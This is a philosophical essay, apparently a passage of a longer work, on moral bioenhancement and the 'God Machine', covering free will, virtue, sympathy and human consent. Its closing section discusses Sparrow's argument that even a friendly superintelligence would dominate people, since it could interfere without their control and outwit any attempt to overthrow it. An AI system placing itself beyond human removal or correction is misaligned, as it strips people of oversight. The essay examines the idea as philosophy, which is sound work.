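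The dilemma doesn't trouble compatibilists much, because they can accept that a person may be responsible for a decision that was fixed in advance. For everyone else, the philosopher Derk Pereboom has devised a Frankfurt case in which nothing fixes the decision in advance. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first came to mind. Nothing determines whether one will, and he might cheat even if one did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if such a reason occurs to him. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Yet he could not have decided otherwise, because the moral reason he needed would have triggered the device.

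Other replies do without a sign. David Hunt imagines that every path in the brain leading to a different decision is already blocked, although the blockage plays no part in how the person actually decides. Critics answer that if all the other paths are blocked, the decision is determined after all. *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives* (Paskell, 2025) presents a new dilemma for examples like Joe's, in which some further step has to come before the alternative.

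Pereboom's example makes it plausible that someone can be responsible without having an alternative, but a God Machine built on the same plan would be very intrusive. It would have to intervene at a step everyone must take before deciding to murder, such as seriously considering it. If 100 people take that step and only five would go on to decide on murder, the machine would alter 95 people who would have stopped on their own. It could avoid this by waiting for the decision itself, but then people could decide on murder, if only for an instant, and the machine would take away their ability to stick to that decision.

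In a sense, Jones does have an alternative, since, as Frankfurt acknowledges, it is up to him whether he acts on his own or because Black makes him. Some defenders of the principle think this "flicker of freedom" is enough for responsibility. Their opponents reply that if Black took over, Jones would not be doing anything himself, so this alternative could not make him responsible.

Both sides of this dispute allow that people whom the God Machine leaves alone can be responsible for what they do. These people still have a flicker of an alternative, which may be enough, and if Frankfurt is right, responsibility doesn't require any alternative. To deny that they are responsible, someone has to hold that responsibility requires an alternative more substantial than a flicker. Pugh reads Harris as holding this position, since Harris thinks a responsible agent's decisions must be able to make a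 difference to what happens in the world, and under the machine the victim survives whatever anyone decides. Pugh finds this requirement controversial, because it may be enough that a person controls whether the act is her own.

### The locked room

In *How to be Good*, Harris compares the person with the idle mechanism to someone who does not know he is in a locked room. Such a person "certainly would not be free to leave". The example comes from John Locke, who imagined a man carried in his sleep into a locked room with somebody he longs to see. The man wakes up and gladly stays.

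Persson and Savulescu agree that the man can't leave but maintain that he stays freely, since he deliberates just as he would if the door were open. They add a variation in which he doesn't know whether the door is locked. He could check, but he freely refrains because he wants to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether he stayed freely depended on what he had freely refrained from finding out.

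Harris later quoted an account of Locke's view, on which the man in the locked room stays voluntarily but "has not freedom to be gone". This is compatible with what Persson and Savulescu say. The man stays of his own accord, so he can't blame the lock for his staying. But whoever locked the door has taken away his freedom to leave, and he could reasonably object to that if he found out.

The locked room is less useful for judging the God Machine than either side suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, staying in the room is different from deciding to stay. The man could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the handle, so the lock removes only his freedom of action. The God Machine can act on the decision itself, so Persson and Savulescu need a true Frankfurt case to defend the freedom of people under it, and such cases are controversial.

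### Does "ought implies can" fall with the principle?

Harris also argues that rejecting the principle of alternate possibilities would mean rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can". This widely accepted principle holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A person who cannot swim, for example, has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Persson and Savulescu find that Harris's argument is not valid as he states it, and reconstruct it as follows:

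1. If "ought" implies "can", determinism is false.
2. If determinism is false, the principle of alternate possibilities is true.
3. Therefore, if "ought" implies "can", the principle of alternate possibilities is true.

It follows that anyone who rejects the principle of alternate possibilities must also deny that "ought" implies "can". This version is valid, but Persson and Savulescu reject the first premise, which holds only if "can" means the power to act differently with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they are. On the compatibilist reading, a man can keep a promise provided that he would keep it if he decided to, and this may be true even in a deterministic world. They are surprised that Harris relies on the premise, because he writes elsewhere in the book that "some version of compatibilism is probably right".

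Harris had already admitted, in a note to *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), that the argument begs the question between compatibilists and their opponents. He adds that people who want to allow a compatibilist reading of "ought implies can" cannot say that rejecting the principle of alternate possibilities logically entails rejecting "ought implies can" too. Persson and Savulescu think even this is confused, since a compatibilist could read "can" in the same way in both principles and keep the link between them. But nothing forces compatibilists to accept the link, so they can reject the principle of alternate possibilities and still hold that "ought" implies "can". Compatibilists who do so claim only that the man in the locked room might have a duty to stay, which he is able to do, and not that he ought to leave.

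The second premise is doubtful too. If determinism is false, some events could have turned out differently, but that does not show that responsibility requires alternatives. People in such a world might be responsible simply because they act for their own reasons.

On the simple compatibilist reading, a person can do something if he would do it if he decided to. Suppose the God Machine acts just before a man decides to kill. He could reach that decision only if the machine failed, and then he probably would kill. The simple reading therefore implies that he can kill, although the machine makes it impossible. To avoid this result, a compatibilist has to add that the man must also be able to make the decision.

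The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better argument that blame requires an alternative. If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, which implies that she could have refrained. But this argument doesn't extend to people who do the right thing, such as a woman who refrains from murder while the machine is idle, since they are clearly able to do what they ought.

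van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, also argues from what a person ought to do, and defends a more modest version of the principle. He holds that someone is responsible for an act only if there has been some occasion on which he could have acted otherwise than he did. People under the God Machine would meet this condition easily, because they could still lie to their friends or steal from a shop.

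### Freedom lost without being missed

Harris has three further examples in which someone loses a freedom without noticing. In one, the authorities have secretly cancelled a man's passport. He is proud of it and values the freedom he thinks it gives him, but border officials would turn him back. Harris thinks it would be odd to say this did him no harm if he never travelled or found out.

In another example, seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. The God Machine secretly replaces the pills with sugar, and the patients die naturally without ever trying to use them. Harris quotes Cassius in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who says that because he can kill himself, he can shake off tyranny whenever he likes. In the last example, the machine comes to dislike Italian and erases Harris's knowledge of it while he sleeps. He asks whether he would have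 lost nothing if he died without ever trying to speak it again.

The examples show that people can lose a freedom or an ability before they try to use it, and that the loss can matter even if they never find out. Harris presents this as a refutation of Persson and Savulescu, who, he says, seem to think people have such capacities only while using them. But their argument doesn't depend on that view. They say the God Machine removes both the freedom and the ability to commit certain acts. They also say a person can act freely without being free to do anything else, which Harris's examples don't contradict. For example, the man with the cancelled passport stays at home freely when he spends August in his garden because he likes it there.

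The examples also differ from an ordinary case under the God Machine because the patients rely on the pills without knowing about the sugar. If they knew, they could make other plans. People under the machine know that it exists, so they would not be counting on an ability they had lost. It is also unclear whether the machine would swap the pills, as Harris assumes. Persson and Savulescu want it to prevent the killing of innocent people who do not consent, and a patient who takes her own life does consent.

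The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between having a general ability and being able to use it in the circumstances. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car still knows how to drive but can't drive anywhere. Erasing Harris's Italian would destroy a general ability, whereas cancelling the passport only prevents its owner from using one. An idle God Machine is more like the cancelled passport, because it leaves people's strength, knowledge and powers of reasoning as they were.

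How much people under the God Machine would lose depends on how valuable it is to be able to do wrong. Most people want to be able to travel, speak a language or control how they die, but few want to be able to murder. The examples therefore support an objection to being deceived, or to losing something worth having, more strongly than an objection to the God Machine. Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in *Better living through chemistry*, arguing that power over people can make them unfree even if nobody ever uses it.

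### Changing a decision or the motives behind it

If the machine had weakened his rage that morning, the man outside the bar would be less likely to attack, but he would still make the decision himself, and nothing would stop him if he chose violence. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas argues that such changes are consistent with Milton's idea that humans are "sufficient to have stood". People may already have the capacity to be moral and still need help, because temptation often prevents them from using it.

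Savulescu and Persson point out that women are no less free than men, although they believe women are by nature more altruistic and less aggressive. Harris agrees that women are no less free. So a gentle disposition doesn't make a person unfree, but being given one by someone else might still affect their freedom. Pugh explains that the answer depends on whether freedom concerns only how a person's motives fit together now or also where those motives came from.

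In a later theory, Frankfurt held that people act freely when they act on desires that they want to be moved by. An addict who hates her craving is not free when it makes her take the drug. On this view, a treatment that weakened a man's rage could make him freer if he had always wished to be calmer. But a powerful machine could meet this test too easily, by changing the man's opinion of his rage along with the rage itself. A philosopher who also considers the history of a desire can say that the man's new calm is not his own if it bypassed his reasoning or if someone else controlled how he acquired it. David DeGrazia, who defends moral enhancement, proposes a milder historical test, under which a desire belongs to a person if he identifies with it and this identification does not come mainly from influences that he would find alienating on careful reflection.

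A drug that a man takes by choice to control his temper could pass all these tests. A secret treatment would fail the strictest one, and would also fail DeGrazia's if the man would be appalled to learn of it. Intervening in the decision itself is harder to defend. In the 2012 story, the would-be murderer feels revulsion at killing and is glad of it, so he may pass Frankfurt's test, but only because the machine produced the feeling.

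John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility offers another way to compare the two methods. They hold that a person is responsible for an action, even if he has no alternative, if it comes from his own way of deliberating and that way of deliberating responds to reasons. A man with a milder temper might still fight to protect his daughter from an attacker, which would show that he was responding to reasons. By contrast, when the machine cancels a man's decision to murder, the outcome comes from the machine and not from his own deliberation.

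However, changing motives affects much more of a person's life. Suppose a man loses his temper 200 times a year and would try to kill someone on one of those occasions. The God Machine would interfere only once. A treatment that weakens his anger would leave him free to choose each time, but it would affect all 200 occasions, including those when he is right to be angry, and it might still not prevent the killing.

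The difference between the two methods also shrinks as the treatment gets stronger. If it made violence unthinkable, the man would be in the position of Alex after the revised Ludovico technique. Some people already find certain acts unthinkable without obviously having lost their freedom. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could "do no other" than refuse to recant, and people admire him for it. Many defenders of the principle of alternate possibilities explain this by saying that Luther's earlier choices, which could have gone differently, helped form his conscience. A man who finds violence unthinkable because a machine altered him can't point to any such choices.

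### Upbringing and the parity principle

Children acquire many of their motives from parents who never asked for their consent, and most people do not think this makes the children unfree as adults. If biomedical treatment threatens freedom more than upbringing does, it should be for some reason other than that it is biomedical. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended a "parity principle" under which the harms and benefits of an intervention in the brain determine whether it is permissible, whatever kind of intervention it is.

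Douglas gives two examples of people who change their emotions without drugs. A man who keeps cheating on his partners avoids situations that arouse his desires. Another man wants to care more about global poverty, so he sets his television to show disturbing images of it too briefly to notice. Douglas argues that if these methods are acceptable, drugs that act on emotions should be too. Harris replies that both men use their understanding, because they choose a method for reasons they can explain.

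Pugh answers that someone who takes a drug to become kinder may also have chosen it for reasons he can explain. And if someone else secretly put the images on the man's television, he would not be using his understanding. Pugh's real-world example of an imposed method is Baker-Miller pink, a shade of paint that early studies suggested could calm aggressive people. A US naval correctional unit painted holding cells with it, and violent confrontations reportedly declined. Even if the paint works, it gives prisoners no reason to behave better.

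Imprisonment raises a further problem for Harris. It prevents prisoners from committing many crimes, and some countries detain people after their sentences end because they are still considered dangerous. Harris could say that altering a person's will is worse than restricting what he can do. But Pugh thinks Harris cannot give this answer, because Harris values freedom of choice and freedom of action only in combination.

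Pugh concludes that critics who appeal to freedom face a dilemma. If this freedom is only moderately valuable, preventing murders may matter more. If it is so valuable that even preventing murders cannot justify violating it, then pink cells and similar methods may be intolerable as well. Critics can escape the dilemma by accepting that conclusion or finding a relevant difference between these methods and biomedical ones.

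One proposed difference comes from Jürgen Habermas's work on genetic enhancement. He attaches great importance to dialogue in which both sides can give reasons and reject them. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a good example, because therapist and patient discuss how the patient thinks and how that might change. A drug given without consent involves no such discussion. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel suggest another difference, that people have most control over influences they can perceive.

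Both proposals count against secret treatment, but neither separates biology from upbringing neatly. A small child may learn to fear dogs from her mother's tense grip long before they can discuss it. But a man who asks his doctor for a drug can discuss it at length and stop taking it if he dislikes the result. Biomedical methods therefore don't threaten freedom simply by being biomedical, and some may threaten it less than a manipulative parent does.

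The God Machine also compares badly with most upbringings because people can't tell when it has influenced them, and the parity principle allows critics to count this against it. A woman can discover that her horror of debt comes from her grandmother, argue with her grandmother about it and perhaps get over it. The man outside the bar knows that the machine exists, but he can't tell whether it made him go home or he decided against the attack himself.

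## What would become of virtue, praise and moral reasoning

Nobody would congratulate the man outside the bar on going home if they knew the machine had sent him, because he could not take credit for hurting no one. Harris thinks the same would be true of everyone who lived under a machine that made grave wrongdoing impossible, and that their good conduct would lose its worth.

### The freedom to fall

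Pugh finds Harris's objection ambiguous. It combines at least three arguments, about virtue, autonomy and learning, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

Harris argues that people deserve credit for a good act only if they could have chosen a bad one instead: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He calls the gap between knowing the good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". A machine that closed this gap would leave people's moral knowledge intact but take away the choice that he thinks virtue requires.

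Anyone persuaded by Frankfurt cases will deny that choosing requires an alternative, and Luther's refusal to recant is a more ordinary reason to doubt that it does. In an even plainer example, David DeGrazia says he is psychologically incapable of stabbing someone he sees as innocent and harmless, although he could probably stab a person who was trying to kill someone he loved.

Harris could answer that DeGrazia, like Luther, formed this character himself. But virtue would then depend on how a person became unable to act otherwise, and people could be virtuous without having the option of vice. Pugh suggests an Aristotelian reading of the objection, which fits this idea better. Aristotle held that people act virtuously when they know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. He also ranked the person who feels no temptation above the one who feels it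 and resists. By this standard, the man outside the bar shows no virtue when the machine sends him home, but a machine's monitoring does not reduce the virtue of a woman who would never consider murder.

Harris's argument about autonomy would matter even to someone who didn't care about virtue. He holds that autonomy requires "the freedom to choose to fall", and he illustrates the joy of freedom with a scene from William Golding's novel *Free Fall*. A small boy sitting by a fountain in a park realises that he can take any of the gravel paths leading away from it, and dances down one. Harris says he would not want to give up freedom for survival, although he admits he might lack the courage to choose freedom.

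The boy is joyful because he has several paths to choose from, and none leads to anything terrible. If the park keeper had closed one that ended at a cliff, the boy could have danced down another just as happily. Preferring freedom to survival is admirable mainly when the survival at stake is one's own. A murderer takes someone else's life and all the freedom the victim would have had, so even someone who valued autonomy above everything would have a strong reason to stop murders. Persson and Savulescu also deny that a right to autonomy could include a right to commit atrocities.

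The third argument, from Harris's *How to be Good*, is that the God Machine would prevent everyone from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that it would prevent only the gravest mistakes, so people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion.

This reply is mostly right. A boy who steals a friend's bicycle can learn what it is like to face him afterwards and how long it takes to win back his trust. Much of what he learns must also apply to worse wrongs, since hardly anyone now learns that murder is wrong by committing it. But some of it doesn't, because he can return the bicycle and may conclude that an apology puts most things right. People learn from funerals, history and novels that some harm is beyond repair, and the machine would not take these away.

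Persson and Savulescu also think that some lessons aren't worth the suffering they require. They quote Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their little daughter. People had told Ivan that such things must happen so that human beings can know good and evil. He asks why they should know it "when it costs so much". His question is hard to answer because the child suffers for a lesson that other people learn.

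Savulescu and Persson's God Machine also keeps people from learning about themselves, because it hides its interventions. A man it stopped from killing someone would wrongly conclude that his conscience had stopped him. If the machine told him the next morning what he had been about to do, he could learn a great deal about himself without anyone having died.

### Little Alex

Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, defends the freedom to do wrong more boldly. He calls his argument the Little Alex problem, after the narrator of *A Clockwork Orange*. The prison chaplain in the novel wonders whether a man who chooses evil might be better, in some way, than a man who has goodness forced on him. Hauskeller thinks he might. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

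1. Before his treatment, Alex can choose between good and evil, and he chooses evil. Afterwards he behaves well because he can no longer do anything else.
2. In losing this choice, Alex has lost something of great value.
3. It is so valuable that a man who has the choice and uses it badly can be better than a man who behaves well only because he must.
4. Moral bioenhancement that made evil impossible would do to everyone what the treatment does to Alex.
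5. A world without evil, if people achieved it in this way, could therefore be worse than a world in which people are free to do evil and some of them do it.

Hauskeller acknowledges that this commits him to the seemingly paradoxical view that the bad can sometimes be better than the good, and he accepts that view.

The novel supports the second step by making readers pity Alex after his treatment, but they have several reasons to pity him. The conditioning makes him sick, leaves him unable to defend himself when his former victims take revenge, and ruins Beethoven for him. The officials who arranged it also show him off on a stage. A reader could object to all of this without thinking that Alex's ability to commit rape was worth keeping. To test the argument fairly, one has to imagine an Alex who is healthy, safe and able to enjoy his music, but who can't decide to hurt anyone. He still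 seems to have lost something, but it is much less clear that he was better off before the treatment, and his victims certainly weren't.

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, published two objections to Hauskeller in 2018. One is that moral freedom may not be valuable in itself, but may act more like a catalyst that makes other things more valuable. For example, a gift is worth more if the giver wasn't forced to buy it. But freedom doesn't improve everything. A torturer who enjoys his work and could leave at any time is no better than one who obeys because his family is in danger, and most people would say he is worse.

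This weakens the third step, which compares a free man who does evil with an unfree man who does good. If freedom matters because it adds value to good acts, it adds no value to an evil act such as murder.

Some invented numbers show what difference this makes for a whole society. Suppose that refraining from murder is worth 2 units if someone does it freely and 1 if something forces them, and that each murder counts as −1,000. In a town of 1,000 people where one person commits a murder, the total is

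(999 × 2) − 1,000 = 998.

If a treatment forced everyone in the town to refrain from murder, the total would be 1,000, almost the same as under freedom. If there were a murder every other year instead of every year, the total under freedom would be much higher. Danaher's objection therefore doesn't show that freedom is unimportant, because a great deal of freely chosen good conduct can outweigh a little evil.

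The God Machine does better than either, provided that people still act freely while it is idle. It would intervene with one person and leave 999 to refrain for their own reasons, so the total would be

(999 × 2) + 1 = 1,999.

A critic who rejects this result has to argue either that the machine's mere presence spoils the other 999 people's choices or that freedom is valuable in itself, however people use it. Hauskeller's argument depends on the second claim, and the story of Alex does little to establish it.

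### Whether enhancement destroys the freedom to do wrong

Danaher also objects to the fourth step. He argues that moral enhancement need not undermine moral freedom at all, and DeGrazia had already given some reasons to think so.

Some philosophers believe that free choices are not part of the ordinary chain of cause and effect. DeGrazia points out that if they are right, a drug can't affect freedom, because a drug is just another cause. If they are wrong, people's choices always have causes, and adding one more doesn't make a choice unfree. He thinks a drug that made him more willing to help a stranger would no more reduce his freedom than the caffeine in his tea reduces his credit for writing a paper.

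The first half of this argument is too quick, because even a will outside the chain of causes has to choose among the desires and fears that the brain presents to it, and a drug could remove some of them. The second half applies well to a mild treatment that someone has chosen, but DeGrazia doesn't extend it to every intervention. He agrees that if a brain implant changed a man's mind whenever he decided to commit a certain kind of wrong, he would be unfree in that respect, even if he had welcomed the implant.

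In his 2017 paper, Hauskeller answers a similar challenge from Inmaculada de Melo-Martín. She had argued that people constantly make themselves unable to do certain things. Someone who works for years at being honest, for example, may end up unable to cheat a customer. If there is nothing wrong with that, she asked, why object to someone who reaches the same point with a pill?

Hauskeller finds the difference hard to define but suspects that it has to do with time. People take years to change their character, and at every step they can have second thoughts and turn back. A treatment that works overnight doesn't allow this, so how people change matters even if they end up with the same character. Ye, in *The Clockwork Orange Predicament of Moral Bioenhancement*, likewise holds that biomedical enhancement rests on a misunderstanding of moral learning and development.

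This is a reasonable objection to sudden, permanent changes, but it hardly applies to a weak drug that someone takes for years and can stop taking at any time. It may even favour the drug over some ordinary experiences. A religious conversion or the birth of a child can change a person's character within days, but people don't usually regard the result as less their own.

Hauskeller also considers the point that other people shape everyone's character to some extent, and replies that social influences normally leave people able to respond in their own way, so they are at least "co-creators" of themselves. He grants that extreme social control can determine what people are just as thoroughly as bioenhancement would, but says this doesn't make bioenhancement any better. His objection therefore applies to any influence so strong that people can't respond in their own way, including the God Machine's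 undetectable interventions.

### What unfree good conduct is worth

DeGrazia thinks moral enhancement might be worth having even if Harris and Hauskeller are right that it would make people somewhat less free. He would accept a treatment that made everyone's actions 25% less free, assuming freedom could be measured, if it also ended war and starvation and gave everyone the basic necessities of life. He also thinks the brain implant would not greatly reduce a man's freedom if it changed his mind only about rape and child molestation, and adds that the man might gain freedom overall by staying out of prison.

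He agrees with Harris that good conduct has special value when people choose it freely. But he holds that good conduct is also extremely important regardless of how freely people choose it, because it gives people better lives. He admits that he asserts this without argument, trusting that most readers will agree.

Most readers probably accept DeGrazia's bargain, because a drowning person doesn't care whether the rescuer was free to refuse. But the choice is easy because his example offers so much in return for lost freedom. A God Machine that only prevented murder, torture and rape would not feed anybody, so someone could accept his bargain and consistently refuse this worse one. His view does defeat the claim that freedom always comes first, but it doesn't establish how much freedom a given number of lives is worth. A benevolent machine that had to decide would need an estimate of that.

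### Sympathy or judgement

Harris and his opponents also disagree about what makes an act moral, and so about what a moral enhancement should change.

Harris thinks an expert in ethics is better at knowing the good and what leads to it, which is different from being better at being good. In *How to be Good* he applies this distinction to someone who feels little sympathy for the world's poor. He writes that such a person may need help in feeling sympathy, but that this is not a moral problem. To act morally, the person only has to know what is right and that they ought to do it. Harris therefore calls enhancing sympathy "ethically otiose", meaning that it serves no moral purpose. He also fears that it would bypass reasoning and work directly on people's attitudes.

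Persson and Savulescu think this ignores weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one ought to do. Harris knows that such failure is common, and his remedy is something like "stiffening the sinews", a phrase from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. Persson and Savulescu reply that this must be a metaphor for stronger motivation, because the weak-willed person lacks enough motivation to overcome temptation. A woman may believe that she ought to give to famine relief and have some desire to, but spend the money on a holiday because she wants the holiday more. If she felt more sympathy for the hungry, she would be more likely to do what she already thinks is right.

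They also deny that stronger sympathy would bypass reasoning. Enhancing sympathy, as they define it, makes people capable of feeling more of it *in response to reasons for it*. Sympathy is always for somebody's suffering or some other state of affairs, so a drug that clouded a person's view of the suffering couldn't enhance sympathy. They grant that sympathy is often misdirected, because people feel more of it for suffering they can see than for suffering far away. They conclude that moral action needs both sound judgement and enough motivation.

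This reply mostly defines Harris's worry away. Persson and Savulescu can say that only a response to reasons counts as sympathy, but a chemist still has to find a drug that produces it. A drug that made people weep at every sad face would not meet their definition, but a company could still sell it as a sympathy enhancer.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake between them. Suppose someone judges correctly what she ought to do in 90% of cases, and acts on her judgement in half of those. If the two are independent, she does what is right for the right reason in

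0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

of cases. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 50%, whereas motivation strong enough to make her act on her judgement nine times out of ten would raise it to 81%. Even if stronger sympathy biased her towards people close by, and her judgement fell to 70% as a result, she would still reach 63%. For a fanatic who always acts on his principles and is usually wrong about them, the advice is the reverse. He needs better judgement, and more motivation would only make him more dangerous.

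Sympathy can also correct a person's judgement. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and feels wicked when he can't bring himself to do it. Harris could say that Huck's real problem was a false belief, which a better education would have corrected. But everyone around Huck had taught him that belief, and only his feeling for Jim kept him from acting on it.

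Harris relies on feelings more than his later remarks suggest. As one method of moral improvement, he recommends in his earlier paper teaching children to put themselves in other people's shoes and "imaginatively experience" what it might be like to be on the receiving end of others' conduct. A child who imagines someone else's pain and feels nothing has not learned what Harris wants to teach. He also says people should learn to be ashamed of their prejudices, and shame works by being unpleasant.

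In *How to be Good*, Harris proposes a "radical feminization of men" as a form of moral enhancement, and considers the evidence for it stronger than the evidence for moral bioenhancement. Persson and Savulescu point out that this would be moral bioenhancement, and that they had already suggested making men more like women in their capacity for sympathy. By then Harris had come to think that the two sides were not so far apart. They still disagree about how often biomedical means would make people think less, and neither side has much evidence on that question.

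Harris gives another reason for people's moral failures, one that neither drugs nor arguments address very well. People are usually busy with something else. They hope to do their work or raise their families decently, but they seldom think about decency itself. Someone who forgets a lonely neighbour over Christmas may know that he should visit and be willing to go, but need reminding. A superintelligence could do a great deal of good just by reminding people at the right moment, without having to change their motives.

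### Three nephews

Suppose three men, Adam, Ben and Carl, each plan to poison an uncle for his money, but none of them does it. The God Machine deletes Adam's decision. Ben has chosen to take a drug that strengthens his sympathy, and when he pictures his uncle dying he can't go on. Carl confides in a friend, who argues with him all evening until he accepts that needing the money gives him no right to kill for it.

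Adam deserves no praise on any of these views. Harris would say that he did only what he had to. Persson and Savulescu would agree that he is as greedy and callous as ever, but would defend the machine because it saved his uncle. DeGrazia would add that losing the freedom to poison a relative matters little. Hauskeller would have to say that Adam might have been better, in one respect, if the machine had let him poison his uncle.

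Persson and Savulescu would regard Ben as a success, because he could have killed his uncle but stopped out of concern for him. Harris would ask whether Ben also understood that the killing was wrong. If he had merely become too squeamish to do it himself, he might hire somebody else to do it while he was abroad. His willingness to do that is a good test of whether the drug gave him what Persson and Savulescu mean by sympathy, since someone whose sympathy responded to reasons would see that the uncle dies either way.

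Carl comes closest to what Harris wants, because he changed his mind after thinking about it. But Carl presumably already knew that murder was wrong, as most murderers do, so his friend may have told him nothing new. The argument may have exposed an excuse he had been making to himself, which would have improved his judgement. It may also have forced him to picture his uncle as a person, or made him ashamed, in which case it worked partly as Ben's drug did. Persson and Savulescu would not object to either effect, though they might worry that Carl would change his mind again a week later, when his friend had gone home and his creditors were calling.

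How much praise Ben deserves depends on what praise is for. People admire those who struggle against temptation and win, and by that standard Carl may deserve more credit than Ben, who had help from the drug. But people also admire those who are kind with hardly any struggle. Harris quotes George Bernard Shaw's definition of virtue as "insufficient temptation", a joke that depends on the suspicion that untempted people are merely lucky. Ben did at least recognise his own coldness and act to change it.

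If a superintelligence secretly put a drug in a man's food that made him more sympathetic, the credit for his kindness would at first belong mostly to the machine. But if he acted on that sympathy for the next twenty years, and approved of it after learning its source, people would probably praise him as they praise a kind person who was lucky to have good parents.

### If nobody had to think about murder

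Most people rarely deliberate about whether to kill someone, so the God Machine would change little in their everyday thinking. The loss would be greater in public life. Courts are among the few places where a society argues in detail about grave wrongs, including questions such as when fear excuses a killing and whether a battered wife who kills her sleeping husband has murdered him. If nobody could commit such crimes, these arguments would gradually stop, and people would know the answers only from old books.

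Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, raises a similar worry about computer systems that help people with morally loaded decisions. She accepts that people are "lazy normative animals" who have to rely on authorities for much of what they do. But she fears that if they relied too much on machines, their "moral muscles" could waste away until people could no longer question their own social practices.

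According to Delacroix, people change their moral views largely because something surprises them in a way that upsets their understanding of the world or their place in it. Habit makes this harder. She compares the problem to one in some machine learning methods, where a system's uncertainty shrinks almost to zero as it collects more data, and after that even very surprising data scarcely change what it has learned. Researchers deal with this by permanently keeping a little uncertainty in the system. Delacroix wants designers of decision-support systems to do something comparable for their users, by regularly jolting them out of their moral torpor.

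This fear is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because no society has lived without grave wrongs. Countries with very few murders offer a partial comparison. People there don't seem any worse at explaining why murder is wrong, but they still read about killings elsewhere, and their courts still try a few murder cases.

The ability to argue about grave wrongs matters most when the accepted list of them is mistaken. If someone had built the God Machine in 1750 and told it to prevent whatever the law punished as a serious crime, it would have left slave traders alone and stopped many slave revolts. Changing that list required people with this ability. Persson and Savulescu's 2016 machine, which might answer to an elected assembly, would need them too, since the assembly would have to judge the borderline cases.

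Those people would have plenty of practice at moral reasoning if they looked beyond crime. DeGrazia cites an estimate, now well over a decade old, that about 50,000 people a day die of hunger, preventable disease and other causes linked to poverty. That is roughly 18 million a year, more than forty times the number of homicides in 2024. The God Machine would prevent hardly any of these deaths, because they mostly result from what people fail to do. Harris insists that people shape the world as effectively by letting things happen as by making them happen. If he is right, people under the machine would still face most of the gravest moral questions, although they might find these easier to ignore once nobody around them did anything terrible.

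Delacroix also wants people to keep practising moral reasoning because she expects a machine that made its own moral judgements to revise them differently from humans, since it would have no deep habits to overcome. Over time, humans would probably become unable to understand its outlook. It might conclude that some ordinary practice, such as eating meat or keeping savings while others starve, was as bad as murder. People who had not argued about the morality of a killing for generations would then have to decide whether the machine was right.

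## Whether consent or oversight could justify the machine's power

A superintelligence might be correct that eating meat is as bad as murder and still have no right to stop people from doing it. Most people think good judgement alone doesn't entitle anyone to rule. A government also needs the consent of the people it governs, or at least has to face the risk that they will remove it. A benevolent superintelligence might have better judgement than any government, but it would be much harder to remove.

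### Freedom as non-domination

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A rider gives a horse free rein, so it goes wherever it likes, but the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Pettit concludes that the horse is not free, and he thinks the same of a slave whose kind master never interferes.

Pettit draws on an older, republican tradition and thinks of freedom as the absence of domination, whereas many people think of it as the absence of interference. If freedom is the absence of interference, the horse and the slave are free as long as nobody stops them. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. It doesn't have to use this power, or even want to.

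Whether the machine would dominate people depends largely on what "arbitrary" interference means. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge those interests. In 2012 he referred instead to interference that the person affected does not control. A machine bound to do what people wanted would not dominate them by the 1997 test, but it would by the 2012 test unless they could also make it stop.

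Laws don't necessarily make people unfree under either test. A tax takes people's money whether they like it or not, but in a working democracy they can contest it in public and vote out the government that introduced it.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". People who don't dominate each other can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is rich and the other poor. An employee whose boss can sack her on a whim can't easily do this. She learns to read his moods and laugh at his jokes, even if he has never sacked anyone.

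### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck sets out the argument in numbered steps, which amount to the following:

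1. People should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate them.
2. Anything that can interfere in people's choices without their control dominates them, even if it never interferes.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices without their control.
4. Therefore, people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers whether limits on the machine could justify its power. If it interfered only when this was good for people, it would still be a benevolent dictator. It might instead ask people what they wanted and simply carry out their wishes. Sparrow thinks this isn't enough either, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens and lose its power if it fails to convince them. Their final check on it is their ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence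 could presumably outwit anyone who tried.

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that will certainly never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but holds that people would still be at the machine's mercy because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

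The second step is the most doubtful. A dozen neighbours acting together could overpower almost any household, so if the mere ability to interfere were enough to make people unfree, hardly anyone would ever have been free. A republican can answer that the law restrains the neighbours. No police force would restrain a superintelligence, so the argument survives, but the objection is now to the machine's unchecked power rather than its mere ability to interfere.

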